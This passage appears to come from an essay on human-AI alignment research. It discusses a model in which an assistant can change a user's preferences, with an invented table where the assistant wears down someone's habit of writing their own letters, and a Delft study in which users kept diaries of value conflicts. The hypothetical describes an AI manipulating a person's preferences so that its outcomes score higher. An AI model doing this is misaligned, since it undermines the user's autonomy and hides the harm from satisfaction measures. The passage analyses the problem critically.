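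The problem is harder when the machine changes people on its own. Shen's part of the tutorial covered a model of this by Micah Carroll, Russell, Dragan and others. In an ordinary assistance game, the person's preferences, θ, stay fixed. In this model, θ stands for the person's whole state of mind, including beliefs and emotions, and the machine's actions can change it.

Suppose someone likes writing their own letters. An assistant can let them write, or keep offering finished letters until they lose the habit and come to prefer the assistant's. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this choice.

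| | Value of writing their own letters | Value of the assistant's letters |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the start | 5 | 2 |
| Preferences after months of offers | 3 | 6 |

If the assistant judges each outcome by the preferences the person would have in it, leaving their preferences alone scores 5 and changing them scores 6, so it will change them. If it judges by the person's original preferences, changing them scores only 2, so it will leave them alone. But an assistant that always used the original preferences could never help anyone acquire a taste they would later be glad of. Neither rule is right in every case, and observing how satisfied the person seems won't show which to use, because they end up satisfied either way.

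This explains the danger better than the complaint about the word "to" does, and it shows why the two directions can't be separate research programs. A machine-learning team that measured only the first direction would record a satisfied user and a well-aligned assistant, while an HCI team that measured only the second would record a person who had adapted smoothly. To notice the problem, someone would have to know what the person wanted at the start and ask what they think of the change.

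Shen's framework sorts research by whether the person or the AI changes, while *Co-Constructing Alignment*, a study in the repository of Delft University of Technology, starts with particular conflicts between an AI system and a user's values. The study criticizes the usual approaches for treating users as "passive recipients of pre-specified values". It argues that people and AI build alignment together during use, and that users know things about misalignment that developers don't. The researchers asked people to keep diaries of the times when an AI system went against their values, and ran a workshop on how they would like to respond.

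That makes it harder to blame the user for a bad system, but it could still leave users to correct the system themselves. A diary can record only what its writer notices, so the person in the letter-writing example might have nothing to report.
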